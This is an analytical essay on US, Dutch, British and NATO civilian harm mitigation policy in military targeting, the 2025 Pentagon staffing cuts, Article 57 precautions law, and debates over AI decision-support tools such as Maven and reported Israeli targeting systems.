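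Two objectives bear most directly on targeting software. One was to give planners better knowledge of the "civilian environment", meaning where people live and move and which services they depend on. The other was to reduce misidentification, partly through red teams that argue against the staff's conclusion before a strike. In Kabul, a red team might have asked whether an innocent man's day could look the same from the air.

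To reduce misidentification, the plan required the Joint Staff to standardize the words that intelligence and operations staff use for degrees of certainty. The Joint Staff did so, but according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) it never set the minimum confidence in the intelligence that a commander needs before treating a target as identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan hadn't required this. A program that labels trucks and buildings needs a threshold of this kind, and without a common standard each command or contractor can choose its own.

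The Department of Defense made the plan's broader aim a standing order in December 2023 with *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), better known as Instruction 3000.17. This is the policy General Pede feared people would mistake for law. To prevent that mistake, the instruction describes the extra steps as "supplementary to the requirements of the law of war" and tells readers not to cite them as "required by treaty or customary international law".

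The order is strict about information and loose about restraint. Commands must consider civilians at every stage of planning, include them in the criteria for comparing courses of action, and gather data on population density and patterns of life where practicable. Complying with the law is also mandatory. For anything further, commanders "should" act "as they deem appropriate to the circumstances". The examples include:

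- considering alternatives to an attack that would endanger civilians, "even when the attack would be lawful"
- demanding more certainty about a target than the law does
- choosing weapons with an adjustable yield, or ones the crew can abort after launch

A commander therefore has to find out who might die but doesn't have to show restraint. Software that followed the order closely would show the expected civilian harm beside every option, include less harmful alternatives, and leave the choice to the commander, without necessarily ranking the gunship first. It would still go further than Maven's public demonstrations, which compared time, distance and fuel.

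The Instruction also requires less than Walzer does. It calls for the services to look for weapons and systems that reduce the risk to civilians with "the same or superior combat effectiveness". When sparing civilians would bring a military disadvantage, it calls for care "consistent with mission objectives" and lets the commander decide how much disadvantage to accept.

Nobody set up a way to tell whether the plan was working. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials carrying out the plan didn't know what would count as improvement. It recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measure the plan's effect, but the Pentagon refused. When the cuts came a year later, the plan's defenders could cite generals' opinions but had no measurements showing that civilian deaths had fallen.

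### A civilian layer in Maven

The Center of Excellence came closest to building software that aims to reduce harm further than the law requires. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes two tools the center worked on in the fiscal year to September 2025.

The first was a layer of civilian information for the shared map in Maven. Army civil affairs troops, who deal with local people and institutions, had already tried something similar in exercises. The centre turned their work into a model that targeting, artillery, intelligence and planning staff could use. It sent an artillery targeting specialist to two corps-level exercises to make the layer work with NATO partners' systems. Another specialist adapted it for regional headquarters that had just started using Maven.

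A map layer that marks civilian sites has an advantage over a separate office that reviews strikes, because an officer choosing a target sees the school or the crowded market on the same screen and doesn't have to wait for a reply. Pede worried that harm-mitigation staff would seem like observers for someone else, and the layer partly avoids that problem. But if nobody updates it, it can make a street look empty after families have moved back in, and a commander may trust it more than a blank map.

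The second tool was a prototype AI assistant. The centre loaded its guidance on civilian harm into AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, and worked with a company to connect the assistant to Maven. The 18th Airborne Corps then tried it in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. The civil affairs section cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent. Three other corps asked for access to improved versions.

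The 97 percent cut in validation time is impressive but narrow, and the centre doesn't give the starting time. If validation used to take a day, it would now take about 43 minutes, and if it took an hour, less than two minutes. The centre also doesn't report whether the faster checks were as accurate, how many errors the staff caught, or whether anyone chose a different target or weapon as a result. Results from one staff section in one exercise can't show an effect on casualties. The centre had also found that military exercises in general lacked a realistic civilian environment, so they are a weak test of a tool for protecting civilians.

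Speed could still matter a great deal. Deptula objected that commanders in a war over Taiwan would have too little time and information to mitigate harm, and a check that takes minutes addresses the lack of time. The centre doesn't specify how staff used the time they saved, mentioning only that the section had more capacity for "other tasks".

A proper test would compare the assistant's answers with what was on the ground, then follow the strikes it informed and count the people killed. The Pentagon was building a data platform for civilian harm records that would have helped, but it was still unusable in user tests before the Army stopped funding it in 2025.

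*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was developing the assistant to speed up the work while cutting the staff who did it. The centre doesn't present the tool as a replacement for staff. But someone still has to keep its guidance current, notice wrong answers and persuade commanders to listen, and far fewer people were left to do that.

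### The cuts

In January 2025 the centre had about 40 people and expected to be fully operational by September. In September it had nine. The department's report calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, although a drop from 40 to nine is more than three-quarters. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* gives a later count of seven. Its author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group that wants the program restored.

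The wider program shrank even more, from just under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time, according to a ProPublica investigation that Defense One republished. Central Command had asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and considered nine the minimum, but it had one when the war with Iran began.

Before Pete Hegseth cut the program, he asked the country's senior commanders to choose among three options: keep it running with 65 percent fewer staff, shrink it to a small office in Washington, or close it. Nine commanders chose the first option. The two in charge of nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three and asked to keep the whole program. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands separately warned the inspector general that the cuts could increase local resistance.

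The commanders' objections carry some weight because the program was supposed to be slowing them down. The Army's civilian leadership disagreed, calling the program redundant, and wanted to abolish the plan and Instruction 3000.17 along with the centre.

Besides the staffing changes, the administration loosened its rules on the use of force, according to more than a dozen current and former national security officials who spoke to Allam (2026) for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. They said it lowered the rank needed to authorize lethal force and widened the categories of people and things that forces could attack.

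The inspector general reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. In February 2025 the evaluators had rated most of them mostly complete. By July they rated all 11 at risk, because one office after another had stopped work while waiting for a decision from Hegseth.

The plan was already running late before the new administration changed it, so the cuts don't explain all of its problems. Fourteen offices had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee didn't settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out. The Joint Staff disputes some of this and considers one objective, setting up the steering committee, to have been finished on time.

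Over the same period, US forces carried out a bombing campaign in Yemen. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* acknowledges that three air strikes there in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. It also states that American forces routinely follow standards "more protective of civilians than required by the law of war".

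The toll doesn't disprove that statement, since a force can follow strict standards and still make terrible mistakes. It also doesn't show what effect the cuts had, because the campaign took place while they were under way. The true toll may also be higher. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents, and for the three it confirmed, nobody from the unit involved visited the site or interviewed witnesses. The Center of Excellence had planned to send people to help with the assessments, but the campaign ended before they set out.

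### Dutch, British and NATO policy

Several American allies adopted the same aim, usually with smaller staffs and looser commitments. The Netherlands went furthest, after learning that its own airstrikes had killed civilians. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, northern Iraq, setting off explosives that wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood. That strike and another Dutch strike in Iraq killed at least 89 civilians, according to an article in Just Security, but the Dutch public heard about them only years later.

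Hawija also shows a risk in having AI minimize a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Staff's method leaves out secondary explosions because analysts can't predict them reliably. A program working from such an estimate could rate a strike on a bomb factory in a crowded district as fairly safe for civilians.

According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Looking Back to Look Forward*, the Dutch defence ministry set up a task force on protecting civilians and began telling parliament about possible harm from its operations. The Dutch measures were less complete on paper than the American ones, but they had steadier political support. The duty to inform parliament also means someone outside the ministry will notice if the effort lapses.

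British policy relies more on commitments made jointly with other countries. Britain, the United States, France and 20 other NATO members signed a 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, as Common Dreams (2022) reported, while Russia, China, India and Israel did not. Signatories promise to restrict or refrain from using such weapons, "as appropriate", where they expect harm to civilians. That goes further than the law, which forbids only excessive harm. But the declaration isn't binding, and Human Rights Watch, which counted 88 endorsing states in November 2025, argues that it will be only as good as the measures each state takes.

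Britain's record on counting harm gives some reason for doubt. Its defence ministry acknowledged only one civilian death, in Syria in March 2018, from years of air strikes against Islamic State. Airwars and other groups found that figure implausible. A government that rarely finds civilian deaths has few cases to learn from or use to correct its software.

NATO has had a policy on protecting civilians since 2016, and the Stimson Center says a key part of it is reducing harm from the alliance's own operations. Slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW, 2024) link that part to NATO's targeting process. Inkstick's *It's Time for NATO to Prioritize Reducing Civilian Harm* argues that the policy is too weak because it mostly encourages members to think about civilians and include them in training. Inkstick's *Europe Is Preparing for War but Not for Protecting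 Civilians* argues that European forces have yet to adapt counterterrorism tools, such as systems for tracking civilian harm, to a war between major armies.

The allies had expected American help with that. The United States and the Netherlands led an international contact group on civilian harm, which more than a dozen countries joined, including Britain. When the two countries hosted the group in Geneva in December 2024, American diplomats called preventing civilian harm "a strategic priority and a moral imperative" (U.S. Mission Geneva, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Event*, 2024). Governments met at NATO headquarters in Belgium in September 2026 to continue the effort. The United States had co-founded it but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

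### American policy in December 2026

The written policy remains, but most of the people who carried it out are gone. The Pentagon still cites Instruction 3000.17 in its reports to Congress, along with a 2016 executive order on civilian casualties. In May 2025 it asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center of Excellence. That law is still in force, so the centre remains open. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, maintains that the department complies with the law by keeping full-time staff at the centre. The inspector general replied that Congress had given the centre specific tasks, and that employing a few people doesn't complete them.

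Funding is the program's weak point. A 2024 staffing study estimated the cost of the whole program at $72.8 million a year. The Pentagon tried to cut the funding for fiscal 2026, but Congress provided $11.6 million, according to information obtained by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. The group believes the fiscal 2027 request contains no money for the program.

Colby has since partly reversed his position. In April 2026, after strikes that included the one on a school in Minab, Iran, he proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time people, about 35 percent of its former size. Regional commands could have their own specialists again, and the centre would move from the Army, which doesn't want it, to the Joint Staff. The commanders Hegseth had polled supported the proposal. In August, ProPublica reported that a partial revival was possible soon but not yet decided.

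Colby has also promised to finish a review of the policy itself by 31 December 2026, and he wants the result to reflect the current leadership's priorities. His April memo said the 70 posts were needed to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay victims, all of which happens after a strike. The civilian layer in Maven, which was meant to help officers before a strike, also needs people to keep it up to date.

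## The view that the law already requires harm to be minimized

Instruction 3000.17 treats the search for less harmful alternatives to a lawful strike as policy that goes beyond the law. People who hold the third position think this understates the law, because treaty and customary rules already require attackers to minimize civilian harm wherever feasible, so for many strikes complying with the law and reducing harm are the same task. If this view is right, a government that cancels its policy would still be legally required to do much of what was in it, and software built only to comply with the law would have to do much of what supporters of the second position want.

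This argument rests mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Earlier treaties required attackers to warn civilians, and lawyers inferred wider duties from them, but the diplomatic conference of 1974 to 1977 was the first to write a full list. Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writing in his own name, goes through that list in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. He argues that the Article is binding rather than mere encouragement of good practice, and that a state that breaks it is responsible under international law.

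### Article 57, clause by clause

The Article opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Quéguiner thinks this duty is binding on its own, because the clauses after it cover only attacks, while "military operations" also includes troop movements and other preparations for combat. Many readers instead treat it as a preamble. On Quéguiner's reading, a force can breach the duty before anyone fires. Building a list of targets ahead of an offensive would probably count as a military operation, and much of AI's use comes at that stage.

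Corn and Smotherman (2025), in *Improving Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in an Era of Maneuver War*, want to build on the same clause for ground combat. They think weighing military necessity against humanity suits air strikes and artillery, which staff plan at a distance, but a junior officer in a firefight has no time for it. They would instead give that officer an expanded duty of constant care.

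The next clause requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. A commander who checks properly and still gets it wrong hasn't broken this rule, but one who bombs on mere suspicion has. In 2003, US forces located Iraqi leaders partly by tracing satellite phones, and attacked buildings without firm knowledge of who was inside. Quéguiner finds this hard to reconcile with the rule, since tracing a phone doesn't show who is carrying it. The attacker must also gather information about the target's surroundings, and update it if time passes between the plan and the strike.

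The third position relies most on the clause about means and methods. It requires "all feasible precautions" in choosing how to attack, so as to avoid harm to civilians or at least minimize it. Some commentators have read this as a duty to bomb accurately in crowded places. Quéguiner thinks it covers much more, and gives examples from past wars:

- **Timing:** in the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries on days and at hours when the workers were away.
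- **Place:** in 1991, the coalition gave up a landing at Kuwait City, partly because street fighting would have cost civilians so much.
- **Angle:** in the same war, pilots approached city bridges from a direction chosen so that bombs dropped too early or too late would fall into the river and miss the houses.

A planning program could compare hundreds of such combinations for one target, which no staff has time to do by hand.

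An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, planners began to doubt that the convoys they were bombing were military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large groups. They sent a slower aircraft to look, paused for more than 20 minutes, and called off the attack when they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. Quéguiner approves of the pause but thinks the planners could still be liable for not having those doubts before the first bombs fell.

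He extends the duty to the people who carry out an attack, so a tank driver who has orders to fire on a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it must at least stop and ask for confirmation. Britain reads the clause more narrowly, as binding only people who have the authority and the practical ability to stop the attack. On the British reading, if a program alerted an analyst that a child had walked into view, the analyst would have no duty under this clause without the power to stop the strike.

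Civilians are also entitled to "effective advance warning" of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances don't permit it. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 about an attack on the Serbian radio and television tower in Belgrade, but struck 11 days later, when the threat no longer seemed real. An attacker that gives a warning still has its other duties. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel's justice minister reportedly said that anyone still in the south could be considered a Hezbollah supporter, a position Quéguiner calls legally untenable. It would be the same mistake to build a program that labels everyone left in an evacuated district as hostile.

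The last of these duties applies when several targets offer a similar military advantage. The attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. For example, a force that wants to disable a telephone network might bomb the exchange in a city or cut the lines at vital points far away. The duty could almost serve as an instruction for software that ranks targets, but it covers few cases because two targets rarely offer the same advantage.

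### Proportionate but still unlawful

Suppose a force wants to destroy an ammunition store next to a workshop, and expects a strike at noon to kill six workers. Assume that six deaths would not be excessive, because the store supplies a whole brigade. At night the workshop is empty, and the ammunition will still be there. The noon strike passes the test of proportionality but breaks the rule on means and methods, because waiting until dark would achieve the same result without killing anyone.

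The proportionality rule requires attackers to compare the harm from an attack with its military advantage, while the rule on precautions requires them to compare the attack with other ways of getting the same advantage. Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, points out that critics often confuse "excessive" harm with "extensive" harm and condemn a strike for its death toll alone (Schmitt 2005). The workshop illustrates the opposite mistake of assuming that a modest toll makes a strike lawful.

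This is a problem for software that only screens out unlawful strikes. A program that tests each option separately would approve the noon strike. If nobody had entered the night strike as an option, the program would have nothing to compare the noon strike with. Either the software or the staff must look for alternatives before anyone can tell whether the strike is lawful.

If the brigade is coming to collect the ammunition at 4 p.m., waiting until dark isn't feasible, and the noon strike may be lawful after all. The rule therefore in effect requires minimizing harm unless the drawbacks are too great, and the dispute is then about which drawbacks count.

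### What counts as feasible

When Britain signed the Protocol, it interpreted "feasible" as what was practically possible in all the circumstances, including those relevant to military success. This seemed to let a force put its military interests first. Britain later changed the wording, and the declaration in the UK Government's *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998) refers to "humanitarian and military considerations". Belgium, Spain and Italy adopted the same interpretation, and a 1996 treaty text on mines and booby-traps also contains it.

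The definition requires a commander to consider both humanitarian and military factors but doesn't specify how to weigh them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, proposes that a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians it would save, and the disadvantages include delay, staff time, danger to troops and a greater chance that the target escapes. Most rules of war don't allow this weighing. For example, a state can't justify deliberately bombing a civilian building by arguing that obeying the ban would put it at a military disadvantage.

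Schmitt considers two concerns that forces often raise, expense and danger to their own troops. He finds no basis in the law for taking expense into account. Once a force has bought a weapon and sent it to the field, it must use that weapon if it is available, makes good military sense and will reduce civilian harm. He does take danger to the attacker's troops into account, but only up to a point. No rule expressly requires soldiers to risk their lives for civilians, but a force may not choose its tactics without regard to civilians. The more civilians are in danger, the more risk he thinks the law can reasonably require soldiers to take. This is closer to Walzer's view than to Kasher and Yadlin's.

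Wolf counts delay as a military disadvantage, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects that a force can't deliberately shorten the time for checking targets and then use the lack of time as an excuse. If 20 reviewers working ten hours each have to check 1,000 targets in a day, each target gets 12 minutes. That limit results at least partly from the force's own choices about how many targets to check and how many reviewers to assign.

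Both points have some merit. Hitting the 1,000 targets quickly may save many lives, including civilian ones, if they are missiles about to launch, but the speed is harder to justify if most are warehouses that will still be there next week.

### American law and the reasonable commander

The United States isn't a party to the Protocol, so Article 57 doesn't bind it as a treaty obligation, but customary law does. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that precautionary duties apply under customary law in every armed conflict and to every kind of weapon.

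American officials accept the core of these duties. The 2023 text of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as quoted by Lawfare, requires feasible precautions to verify a target and to reduce the risk of incidental harm. An earlier revision required feasible precautions to protect even civilians whom the enemy uses as shields, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*.

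American lawyers have objected more to how far the Protocol goes. W. Hays Parks, an influential critic of the treaty, accepted that custom requires "ordinary care" to minimize civilian casualties. He thought the Protocol demanded more than that from attackers and less from defenders, who have more control over where civilians are. His version of the law would still require a force to wait for dark in the workshop case, since ordinary care would be enough to avoid those deaths.

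Lawyers judge whether an attacker did enough by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in the same circumstances, with the information available at the time. If a satellite could photograph a doubtful target, Schmitt would have the commander consider how long the image would take, how much doubt it would remove, who else needs the satellite, and any risk to the equipment and its operators. A commander may therefore be right to strike without the image, even though the satellite could have taken it.

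Outside reviewers apply this test after the event to evaluate what happened, while commanders apply the law through training and supervision. Nasu (2025), a law professor, thinks this leads the two groups to reason differently. Decision-support software could give reviewers more evidence if it records the options it displayed. A commander who chose the noon strike when the night strike was third on the list would then have to explain why.

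One mistake doesn't prove that a force's precautions were inadequate. A committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal said precautions might work in a very high percentage of cases and still sometimes fail. Quéguiner agrees, but he would also have investigators examine each incident, and he thinks a force must change precautions that have led to civilian losses. This is especially important with software, because an error in a program can affect every strike it supports until someone fixes it.

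### Precision-guided weapons and the duty to use what one has

If AI can verify targets better than people alone can, a force that has it may be legally obliged to use it. Lawyers debated a similar duty to use precision-guided weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Danielle Infeld argued in 1992 that no rule required an attacker to use the most discriminating weapon available, as long as the attack was proportionate. In 2000, Stuart Belt argued that a customary rule was emerging that required attackers to use precision weapons in urban areas.

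Schmitt rejected Belt's rule. He argued that laser-guided bombs were more accurate than satellite-guided ones but scarcer, so a sensible commander might reserve them for targets where they would make a large difference. If fighting in cities lay ahead, this could even save more civilians. Quéguiner puts more weight on the duty, and says that a force must use precise weapons if it has them and can practically use them. The two largely agree, since both make the duty depend on circumstances and both say the law doesn't oblige a state to buy such weapons, even if it can afford them.

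Opponents of a duty to use precision weapons argued that it would penalize the better-equipped side. Two armies in the same war would face different standards, although the law of war is supposed to treat them equally. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the subject, called this an "inadmissible discriminatory bias". Schmitt replied that the law exists to protect civilians, and that an enemy's lack of equipment is no reason to take less care of them. The rule is also the same for both sides. Each must do what is feasible, and a better-equipped force can do more.

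Another objection was that states would stop developing precision weapons if owning them brought heavier duties. Quéguiner found this unconvincing, because armies want accurate weapons mainly for military reasons. Heavier duties may be more of a deterrent for some AI tools. An army will buy software that finds tanks even if it brings added duties, but a tool that only looks for civilians has less military benefit, and a cautious defence ministry might prefer to avoid the duties by not having it.

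Schmitt's reason for saving the best bombs applies much less to software, because a program can be used again after it checks a target. The people who read its alerts, the drones that supply its pictures and the links between them may run short. A commander who has all of these and a reliable program would have trouble arguing that a two-minute check was infeasible.

It is hard to show that the program is reliable. An air force can measure how far its bombs land from their aimpoints, but the accuracy of a program that recognizes targets can change with the weather. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time, while soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time, and that Maven did worse in snow. Human Rights Watch warns that tests and simulations can only partly assess AI systems. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from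 the Minab School Strike*, which examines the failure to verify a target in Iran in 2026, argues that the duty to verify must include ensuring that any AI used is accurate and reliable.

The duty can therefore also count against using AI. In one of Wolf's examples, a force can sort potential targets with a slow method that uses only people or a fast one that uses AI, and the AI wrongly flags more civilians. Choosing the slow method is then a precaution, which the force must take if feasible. Wolf adds that AI is not inherently worse at this. If it made fewer errors, the same reasoning would favour using it.

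The legal minimum rises with capability, although the wording of the rule stays the same. A commentary in the West Point Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series describes the meaning of "feasible" as evolving with new ways of gathering and combining information. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* predicts more broadly that AI will make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective.

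That may happen with verification, where a force can compare a program's error rate with a human team's. It seems less likely when commanders weigh civilian lives against military disadvantage, since a commander with a more accurate forecast of deaths must still decide how many are too many.

### Verification when software proposes the target

Most legal writing about AI and verification concentrates on whether the person who approves the target has enough time or trusts the machine too much. Wolf argues that the duty begins much earlier. Someone must first decide which groups of people or objects are lawful targets, then choose a method for sorting individuals into those groups and the features it will look for. A person or machine then has to do the sorting and find the target. An error at any of these stages can kill civilians, so he argues that a force must take feasible precautions at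 all of them.

Carelessness at one stage of targeting can't be made up for at another. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for a different building. Checking carefully that the intended building was a lawful target could not have prevented this.

Wolf illustrates the stages with Lavender and Where's Daddy?, two Israeli systems that +972 Magazine described in 2024, but does not vouch for the magazine's account. Lavender reportedly scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Wolf calls a uniform a proxy feature, because the law allows an attack on enemy soldiers for belonging to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is only evidence that they do. The fighters in Gaza wore no uniform, and without one a program may combine many weaker signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address.

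In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten of a system's signs has a 90 percent chance of being a fighter, and one who shows eight has a 70 percent chance. Accepting eight signs would catch many fighters whom the system would miss if it required all ten, but it would also put more civilians on the list. Wolf treats the choice of how many signs to require as a precaution in itself, so a commander has to weigh it and can't leave it to the engineers as a technical detail.

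The first step is to measure how often the system is wrong, because the value of other precautions can't be judged without that. Suppose a better set of signs would halve the errors but delay the system. If 200 of the 1,000 people on a list are civilians, the improvement would take 100 civilians off it. If only 10 are civilians, it would take off five. The delay might be feasible in the first case but not in the second.

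What the error rate measures also matters. Suppose a program screens a million people, 10,000 of them fighters. If it finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians, its list will contain 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians. A commander who heard only the 1 percent figure might assume that nearly everyone on the list was a fighter.

A human reviewer can catch some of these errors, especially by using evidence that the program hasn't already considered. Reviewers of Lavender's recommendations reportedly checked only whether the person was male, which could catch a woman flagged by mistake but not a man. Reviewers can also ask whether a recommendation looks plausible, but Wolf thinks the value of this depends on their time, training and understanding of the system.

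Perfect verification of targets would satisfy only one part of Article 57. The Where's Daddy? system reportedly alerted operators when a target arrived home, where he would then be attacked. Even if the system had identified the right man every time, his family and neighbours would still have been in danger. Wolf notes that choosing the home as the place of attack would appear to maximize incidental harm, which falls under the article's clause on means and methods.

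### The 2023 change on doubt

The Protocol also requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Britain accepts this presumption only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and says that it doesn't override the duty to protect troops.

For years, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law required attackers to presume that people and objects are civilian. It warned that fighters would exploit such a presumption by hiding among civilians, putting those civilians in more danger. On 31 July 2023, the Pentagon reversed its position and recognized a legal duty to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates that the people or objects are military objectives.

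Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer who teaches at Duke, criticized the change within days. In *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, Dunlap (2023) imagines a young sergeant entering a hostile town where a crowd is milling about. She senses that something is wrong, but her superiors have told her to start by presuming that the people are civilians. She relaxes, and fighters in plain clothes ambush her unit. Dunlap also wonders whether she could point her rifle at the crowd while working out who they are, or whether someone might later accuse her of threatening civilians.

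He would have soldiers require facts before any attack and presume nothing, including that everyone is an enemy. He worries that a presumption leads lawyers to argue about how much evidence is enough to overcome it, and he quotes Colonel Ted Richard, who feared that advisers would demand more and more certainty. Sean Watts and Hitoshi Nasu raised a related concern in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, that an enemy would infer from the presumption that American forces were going to hesitate.

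The sergeant's case is less troubling than Dunlap suggests. The presumption concerns whom a force may attack, and watching a crowd warily or taking cover isn't an attack. Under the revised text, a commander also need only decide in good faith on the information available at the time, and may attack despite some doubt. A more favourable commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series welcomed the Manual's newly explicit treatment of this decision.

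Dunlap has a better point about clarity. When the US Department of Defense announced the revision, it said that the law doesn't prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflict. Dunlap asks what the phrase means, and whether the duty weakens when the fighting gets faster. A developer who has to set a confidence threshold would have the same questions and couldn't answer them from the phrase.

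Dunlap's approach and the presumption of civilian status would often lead to the same result for the target, because both require some evidence before an attack. They may differ more over bystanders. A program that estimates civilian harm needs a rule for counting unidentified people, such as the four who stood near Mullah Omar in 2001. The presumption would add all four to the estimate. Without it, a developer could leave them out as "unknown", which would make the strike look safer than the evidence justified.

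### What the law still leaves to policy

Even the widest reading of Article 57 permits a good deal of civilian harm. If the brigade is about to collect the ammunition and the force has no better weapon or angle of attack, it may lawfully strike at noon, even though the strike would kill the six workers. If the gunmen in Afghanistan had been hitting the convoy and no gunship had been on its way, the pilots could lawfully have bombed the buildings as long as the expected harm to the neighbours wasn't excessive. A policy with a casualty cut-off of zero could forbid both attacks even though the law allows them.

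The rule on choosing between targets applies only when they offer a similar military advantage, so it doesn't require a commander to accept a noticeably smaller advantage to save civilians. Article 57 also doesn't require a force to pay the families of people it has lawfully killed.

The largest gap concerns the ability to take precautions. Schmitt thinks states may have a moral obligation to buy technology that spares civilians, but that the law leaves the decision to them. The same reasoning would probably apply to staff. If a government dismisses its civilian-harm specialists and stops updating the civilian layer in Maven, fewer precautions will be feasible in the next war, so its commanders will be legally required to take fewer.

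One could reply, drawing on Human Rights Watch's argument about time, that a force shouldn't benefit from a shortage it created on purpose. But that argument applies more easily to a commander who rushes a review than to a government that cuts a budget. Schmitt doubted that states would accept a legal duty that limited how they spend their defence money.

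## The view that neither goal should be left to optimization

Before targeting software can pursue either goal, meeting the legal minimum or sparing more civilians, someone has to turn that goal into something a program can score. Critics who hold the fourth position object to this step. They think a person must decide whether the deaths expected from an attack are too many, and they doubt that anyone will really decide this once a program has ranked the options. They also warn that software that makes each strike safer can still lead to more deaths if it makes strikes much easier to carry out.

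### Judgement and scoring

Jessica Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, sets out the objection to scoring. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the law gives no rate for converting one into the other, but leaves the comparison to the judgement of a reasonable commander.

A program that ranks strikes needs an exchange rate between military value and civilian deaths. Suppose it gives a bridge 60 points, subtracts five for each expected death, and approves any strike with a positive score. It would approve a strike expected to kill 11 people and reject one expected to kill 13. The law gives no basis for subtracting five points rather than four or eight, but the score on the screen looks as exact as a physical measurement.

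Dorsey traces this habit of counting to the Vietnam War. The US military ran a computerized survey, the Hamlet Evaluation System, that rated villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Much of the data was guesswork, and some officials manipulated it. Critics later coined the term McNamara fallacy, after the defence secretary of the time, for the broader error of concentrating on what one can measure and treating everything else as irrelevant.

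During the Cold War, planners began to estimate collateral damage, first to buildings and later to people. In the late twentieth century, the doctrine of network-centric warfare linked sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could act faster. After 2001, American drones carried out "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour matched a pattern, often without anyone knowing who they were. Casualty cut-offs then made approval depend on the number of expected deaths. Dorsey argues that AI continues this trend faster and on a larger scale.

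Dorsey thinks relying on numbers distorts decisions. Numbers leave out harm that is hard to count, such as displacement, mental injury and the loss of a family's income. People's later judgements also drift towards a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the cut-off is 20 and the estimate for a strike is 12. The strike looks acceptable, and the commander may never ask whether waiting until night would reduce the estimate to zero. Dorsey wants commanders to take every precaution they can first, and to weigh proportionality only for the harm that remains. In this she agrees with people who think the law already requires commanders to minimize harm, but she doesn't trust a scoring system to do it.

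Her evidence that scores displace judgement in targeting is mostly indirect. It comes from history, legal reasoning and other fields such as medicine, where one study found that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support.

Commanders also used numbers long before AI, and they still need them. An officer who has no idea whether a strike will kill two people or 200 can't judge whether the harm would be excessive. Outsiders can use numbers too. If a strike was forecast to kill two people and killed 40, they can see that something went wrong. Dorsey accepts this, and wants forces to measure the same kinds of harm before and after a strike so they can learn from the difference.

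Her critique therefore works better against a program that decides how many deaths are too many than against one that estimates how many there will be. Zhou and Greipl (2024) make a similar distinction in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*. They write that AI does well when people can state a clear goal as a mathematical problem, such as choosing a weapon or positioning forces, but that the evaluations the law of war requires can't be converted into formulas.

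Even the choice of weapon isn't always purely technical. If a smaller bomb would spare people nearby but is more likely to leave a missile launcher working, someone has to decide how much extra risk to accept.

### What happens to the time saved

When software does in minutes what used to take hours, a commander can use the time saved to check the target again or to strike another one. Stewart and Hinds (2023), a military adviser and a legal adviser at the Red Cross, explain that going slowly, which soldiers call tactical patience, lets forces see more, understand more and develop more options.

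Some of the evidence needed to judge a target takes time to appear. A "pattern of life" is a record of who comes and goes around a target and when, so compiling one means watching for as long as those movements take. Old footage is a poor substitute after a sudden change. In August 2021, video of Kabul from earlier months would have shown the city before the Taliban took it. After the strike on Zemari Ahmadi's car that month, the head of Central Command said his forces hadn't had time to develop a pattern of life.

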